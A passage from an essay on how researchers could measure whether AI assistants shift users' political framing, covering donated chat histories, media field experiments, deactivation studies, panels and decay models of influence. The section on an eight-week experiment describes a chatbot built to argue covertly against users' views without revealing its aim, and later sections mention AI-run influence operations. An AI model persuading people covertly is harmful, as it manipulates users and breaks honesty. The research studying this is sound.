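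Donors are also unusual. Of 932 people who started the survey for *LLMs as Oracles*, 139 qualified and 52 finished. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. People with something to hide are probably less willing to donate, and the conversations they withhold may be the ones in which they rely on an assistant most. Payment can widen participation, and some researchers now obtain histories from a company that pays people for them, as in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026). The company then has some control over who can study the data.

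Browser extensions can record answers as people receive them, or put the same questions to many real accounts, as in the Princeton audit. Participants in that audit read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software removed sensitive details. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) cites an audit that found other AI browser extensions sharing prompts, web pages and identifiers with outside trackers. People who know that researchers are recording them may also avoid some subjects.

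Only the companies can see nearly everything their assistants tell people, including which version and which memories produced an answer. OpenAI reported 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, so its logs could reveal changes in emphasis far too small for any donation study to detect. But Metaxa and Engler doubt that companies will share such data reliably, because social media companies repeatedly restricted researchers' access and some took legal action against researchers. Both want legislators to protect researchers who audit assistants or study their users.

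Companies could publish useful figures without releasing conversations. Each month, a company could apply an agreed codebook to a random sample of answers about rents and report how many mentioned supply, fairness or allowances, with separate counts for new and long-term users. Outside auditors would need to check the sampling and coding, because the company would be reporting on its own product.

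## Long field experiments and panels, from free VPNs to chatbots

Researchers can test whether people adopt assistants' frames by changing what a random group of people use in their daily lives for weeks or months, then comparing them with the other participants. Even a complete record of what assistants tell people cannot show this. Researchers used this method to study foreign websites, television channels and social media before they tried it with chatbots.

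### Free access to the uncensored internet

In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to a virtual private network (VPN), which let them reach websites that China blocks. They followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Access alone had little effect. About half of the students who were given it never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on foreign news.

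Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* by rewarding correct answers to quizzes about its articles. The quizzes lasted four months, but the students kept reading foreign news afterwards. They became better informed, trusted the government less and grew more pessimistic about the economy, and these changes were still there about a year later. Since the students were still reading, the experiment doesn't show how long the changes would have lasted if they had stopped. The students also passed on a little of what they learned to their roommates.

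A study that gives people an assistant could fail in the same way as the free VPN offer. If few participants ask about rents, the study will find no change in how they see rent control, whatever the assistant would have told them. Researchers could pay people to ask, but someone paid to read an answer may think about it differently from a tenant who urgently needs help with a letter.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

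In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and paid a random 40% of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. CNN's coverage was much more critical of President Trump. After about a month, the CNN group knew more about subjects that Fox had covered little, such as the lasting effects of Covid-19. They were also about 11 percentage points less likely to say that the president should prioritize containing violent protests over fighting the virus.

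The question about priorities measures salience, so it comes closer to measuring framing than a question about voting would. Broockman and Kalla attributed many of the changes to each channel's choice of what to report.

Most of the effects in the CNN experiment had faded about two months later, after participants had gone back to their usual viewing. In Beijing the changes lasted, and participants kept reading. Both results fit the idea that a medium's influence persists mainly while people keep using it, although the two experiments differed in many other ways. The CNN experiment was also small enough that, if people's answers correlated at 0.7 over time, it would usually have missed any effect below about 0.16 SD.

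### Weeks without Facebook

Other researchers have taken a medium away. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and three other economists recruited about 1,700 Facebook users and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who deactivated knew less about the news, and an index of their political polarisation fell by about 0.16 SD. They also used Facebook less for weeks after the payments ended.

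Allcott and a larger team repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one. This time, the effects on polarisation were close to zero and precisely estimated. The first result may have been partly due to chance, or Facebook may have mattered less during an election that dominated every other medium. A single deactivation study of assistants would likewise leave doubt about whether its result was due to chance or to the period in which it was run.

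### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's earlier view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

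| What participants used | Shift in attitudes | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Covertly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks | 0.034 SD | 1 point |
| Ordinary chatbot for eight weeks | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 points |

One open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. Timing could explain part of the gap, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to wear off, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. In the earlier experiment on college tuition, Chen and colleagues found that 57% of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. At that rate, the open conversation would still have an effect of about 0.20 SD five weeks later, six times the covert effect.

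The covert effect is too small for an experiment of this size to measure well. If the three groups were equally large and people's answers correlated at 0.7 over the eight weeks, a comparison of changes would have a standard error of about 0.034 SD, as large as the estimate. The 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.10 SD. This would rule out a covert effect near 0.36 SD, but it would be compatible with no effect or with one almost three times the estimate.

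### How often the policy came up

The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone with the covert chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. Suppose each participant had five conversations a day, or 280 in eight weeks. If 3.9% were political, as in the public conversations that Zu classified, about 11 would be political. If one in 50 of those concerned the policy, the average participant would have discussed it 0.2 times, and roughly four in five would never have discussed it.

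In that case, covert argument could be quite powerful when it happens. If a fifth of the participants discussed the policy once and the others did not change, an average shift of 0.034 SD would mean a shift of 0.17 SD among those who discussed it, almost half the effect of an open conversation. If everyone had discussed it three times, each discussion would have added only about 0.011 SD.

If exposure was rare, an assistant that presents many subjects in the same way could have a much larger total effect on framing than one that waits for a single policy to come up. If exposure was common and people hardly changed, there is less reason to expect subtler differences in emphasis to have much influence. Researchers who repeat the experiment should therefore record every relevant conversation. They should compare treated participants who raised the policy with people in the ordinary group who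 also raised it, rather than with the whole ordinary group, because people who bring up a policy are probably more interested in it.

### What the experiment does not test

Kalla tested whether covert arguments change people's attitudes to one policy, not how they frame it.

The experiment also cannot measure the influence of a chatbot's default output, because both the covert group and its comparison group used a chatbot for eight weeks. That would require a group that has no assistant or uses one that frames issues differently.

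The covert chatbot also had a harder task than a typical assistant because it always opposed what the user believed. That should provoke more resistance than a familiar-sounding answer that leaves out one option. But the chatbot was trying to change minds, which an ordinary assistant usually isn't, so the result can't serve as an upper or lower limit on framing drift.

### How small shifts might add up

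*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer several perspectives, argues that small nudges, such as selective facts and embedded assumptions, can compound into significant influence. Whether they do depends on how quickly the effect of each nudge wears off.

For illustration, assume that an assistant shifts a person's framing by 0.034 SD in every eight-week period. The figure comes from covert persuasion, so applying it to framing is an assumption, not a finding. At the end of each period:

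total shift = share retained × previous total + 0.034

If some fixed share of the total fades in every period, the shift approaches a limit:

limit = 0.034 ÷ share that fades

| Share that fades every eight weeks | Shift after one year | After three years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 SD | 0.66 SD | None |
| 10% | 0.17 SD | 0.30 SD | 0.34 SD |
| 30% | 0.10 SD | 0.11 SD | 0.11 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD | 0.07 SD | 0.07 SD |
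| 60% | 0.06 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.06 SD |

All five rows start from the same result after eight weeks, so an eight-week experiment cannot show which one is right. A year-long experiment with 1,000 people in each group would usually detect a shift of 0.22 SD but miss one of 0.07 SD.

Studies of persuasion suggest that effects fade fairly quickly. In the tuition experiment, 57% of the effect remained after five weeks, equivalent to losing about 60% every eight weeks. In the contests between AI and human debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months, equivalent to losing about 30% every eight weeks. At these rates, the shift would level off at 0.06 or 0.11 SD, respectively.

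However, the two measurements don't fit a single constant decay rate. At the rate in the tuition experiment, less than 1% of an effect should remain after ten months. The results may differ because the experiments used different issues and models, or because most of an effect fades quickly while a small part lasts. If 14% of the shift from each eight-week period were permanent, the lasting part would grow by about 0.03 SD a year. Most studies couldn't detect growth that slow, but in this model it would continue indefinitely.

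The calculation also assumes that every period adds the same amount, but people may come to rely on the assistant more. *Tailored to you*, the experiment on personalised chatbots, reports that over successive sessions participants in every group rated the chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and disclosed more about themselves. If greater trust made each answer more influential, the shifts would compound, with each one making the next larger. The experiment doesn't establish that this happens, and its researchers caution that they can't tell whether closeness causes disclosure or the reverse.

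Finally, the starting figure is uncertain. If the true covert effect were 0.10 SD, every number in the table would be about three times as large, and if it were zero, no effect would accumulate.

### Two weeks without an assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Facebook design to study existing users, as non-users were becoming scarce. Between May and July 2026, the researchers asked 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, 306 for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

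The researchers gave the comparison group a day off so that both groups would have agreed to give something up, which should make them less likely to drop out at different rates. The day off also made it harder for participants to guess what answers the researchers wanted from each group.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person. In 7.7% of their written answers about their social lives, participants described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues.

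Two weeks after the break, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD. This is surprising if using the assistant caused the loneliness, because people had gone back to using it. However, the two-week group reported using it less than before. Uneven dropout may also have contributed. Only 66% of the one-day group answered the follow-up, against 76% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn $80 for giving up AI and the one-day group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for missing answers in their main analysis, but such adjustments work only if the people who dropped out resemble those who stayed in ways that the researchers measured.

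### Adding frames to a deactivation study

A team could use the same design to test whether people's answers to questions about disputes, options and neutrality move away from the assistant's usual frames during a break. The loneliness experiment could reliably detect effects of about 0.13 SD, so detecting a framing effect of 0.034 SD as reliably would take about 8,600 people.

The people in such a study would not represent all users. Taking part meant accepting $40 for each week without AI, which people who depend on an assistant for their work would probably refuse. Some participants would also break the rules. In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished the main study fully complied. Blocking a list of AI websites also doesn't easily remove the AI summaries above search results, so participants could still read some AI-written answers.

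How long someone has used an assistant may be more informative than their daily hours. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but not among those who spent more time on it each day. If assistants change frames slowly, researchers should also expect larger differences among long-term users. But the study randomized only the break, so early and late adopters may differ in other ways.

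### Why a learned frame may survive a break

People who stop using an assistant for two weeks get no new exposure to it, but they don't forget what they have learned. Suppose a tenant has learned from an assistant to see high rents as the result of planning rules. After two weeks without it, the tenant still knows how those rules limit building and may notice them in news stories about housing. Friends and newspapers may use the same frame, whether or not they got it from an assistant.

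If frames are permanent, there is no change to detect after people stop using an assistant, and even if frames fade, the expected change over two weeks is small. Suppose two years of use have shifted someone's framing by 0.20 SD, and 30% of the shift fades every eight weeks after they stop. Only about 8.5% of it, or 0.017 SD, will have faded after two weeks. To detect that, a study would need more than 30,000 people in each group if answers correlated at 0.7.

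If a deactivation study finds no change, therefore, assistants may not have affected people's frames, or their effects may persist after people stop using them. The near-zero effects of leaving Facebook for six weeks are similarly ambiguous because people may have kept attitudes they acquired over years of using it. Deactivation is better at measuring the part of an effect that depends on recent use.

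A break doesn't stop spillover either, since participants who ask a colleague instead may hear something the colleague read in ChatGPT that morning.

### Twelve months of chatbot use

Panels can follow people for longer because participants don't have to give anything up. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to test whether changes in the use of chatbots for social purposes came before or after changes in loneliness.

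Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

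The first result fits the deactivation experiment, in which loneliness fell when people stopped using AI. But the panel examined companionship and the experiment examined mostly practical use, so neither directly confirms the other. Measures in a panel on framing could easily disagree in a similar way. A single question about whether rent control is mainly about supply might respond to last week's news, while an index of several questions would change more slowly. Researchers should choose their primary measure in advance.

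A panel of this size, split evenly between users and non-users, would usually detect a difference of about 0.10 SD over the year. Without fading, the shift would accumulate to 0.22 SD, which is large enough to detect. If 30% faded every eight weeks, the shift would be about 0.10 SD, close to the smallest the panel would usually detect. As in any panel, though, a difference could have other causes, which an experiment of the same length would rule out.

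### Longer experiments that could carry framing questions

One existing design assigns people to topics rather than to different assistants. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment, run with OpenAI, that randomly assigned people to talk to an AI every day about personal issues, non-personal issues or whatever they liked. In earlier short experiments, people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time, and the researchers wanted to know whether these findings would hold up over a longer period.

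With this design, researchers could choose the subject instead of waiting for it to come up. They could ask one group to consult an assistant about local housing problems several times a week and another to consult it about cooking. If the housing group became more likely to describe rents as a question of supply, the conversations would probably have caused the change. But that effect would include both the assistant's framing and a month of thinking about housing, so a third group should research the same problems without AI.

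*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would come closer to everyday use. It would divide 600 to 900 people into three groups for six months. One group would get free access to an assistant with ordinary settings, another would get the same assistant with instructions to present several perspectives and flag uncertainty, and the third would get no access to it. Participants would report their views at the start, after three months and after six. Software or diaries would record the subjects they asked about but not the full conversations.

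The proposed experiment would rightly test default output, because nobody would tell the assistant to persuade. But its groups are too small for the effects it might find. With 300 people per group and a correlation of 0.7, it would usually miss anything below 0.18 SD. If an assistant added 0.034 SD every eight weeks and none of it faded, the shift after six months would be about 0.11 SD, and detecting it would take almost 800 people per group. As noted in the proposal, members of the third group could also use other assistants, which would make any difference even smaller.

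The proposal already includes questions about how participants think AI influenced them, so open questions about what they think each dispute is about would be easy to add. The existing questions can't replace a measure of framing, since people often fail to notice an assistant's slant. If researchers stored only subject categories, they also couldn't check which frames participants had read. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that records of real conversations are more realistic than controlled experiments but are not designed to show cause. A long experiment that kept coded records of the assistant's answers would combine the two.

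### Is influence outside experiments small?

The covert result supports one side of a wider dispute. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, makes a similar argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), accepting that chatbots persuade people in experiments but thinking it harder to win someone's attention, and harder still to change an established view. David Rand, who has worked on several of the persuasion experiments, also calls engagement "a high bar to clear", according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

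In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects in real campaigns and finds none. In one campaign before the 2026 midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to chatbots that texted them, and 10% to 20% of those, or two to three of every thousand voters targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many replied to their own posts because nobody else did.

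These figures are good evidence that people often ignore unwanted messages, but weaker evidence about what happens once people engage. Some campaigns were also not mainly trying to persuade people. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes them as using AI texting to hear from more voters and only sometimes to change their minds.

Tadepalli's evidence from election results is less convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. An error that large could easily hide a one-point gain from the ads. The last polls would also already include any voters the ads had persuaded by then. And ads don't hold conversations, so their failure would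 be weak evidence about chatbots.

Researchers on the other side argue that people already meet AI in ordinary text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle and that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. They also tested whether AI could get people to donate money to Save the Children, and found it more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

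Their results also complicate Simon's point about established views. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Some of these people may have opposed the policy only mildly, though, and all of them had agreed to take part in a conversation.

People may even resist AI less than they resist one another. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Tomaino wanted to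 know whether people could adopt AI's biases, but people give up a preference for morning exercise much more easily than a view about their rent.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since both accept that conversations can change minds and that a persuader must first get people to engage. They disagree mainly about how often people will engage. Users of everyday assistants start the conversation themselves, so persuasion is limited by how often their questions touch on a disputed subject. Practical requests may also affect how users frame issues, but no field experiment has yet shown this.

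Whether an effect is small also depends on the comparison. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, so the one-point covert effect, if real, would be fairly large for an advertisement. Researchers attributed shifts of only about 0.01 SD to Fox News and to the Associated Press's change of wording. If half of a population used an assistant that moved them all by 0.034 SD in the same direction, average opinion would move by 0.017 SD before any spillover. An assistant that argued against each user's existing view, as the covert chatbot did, would push supporters and opponents towards each other and might leave the average unchanged.
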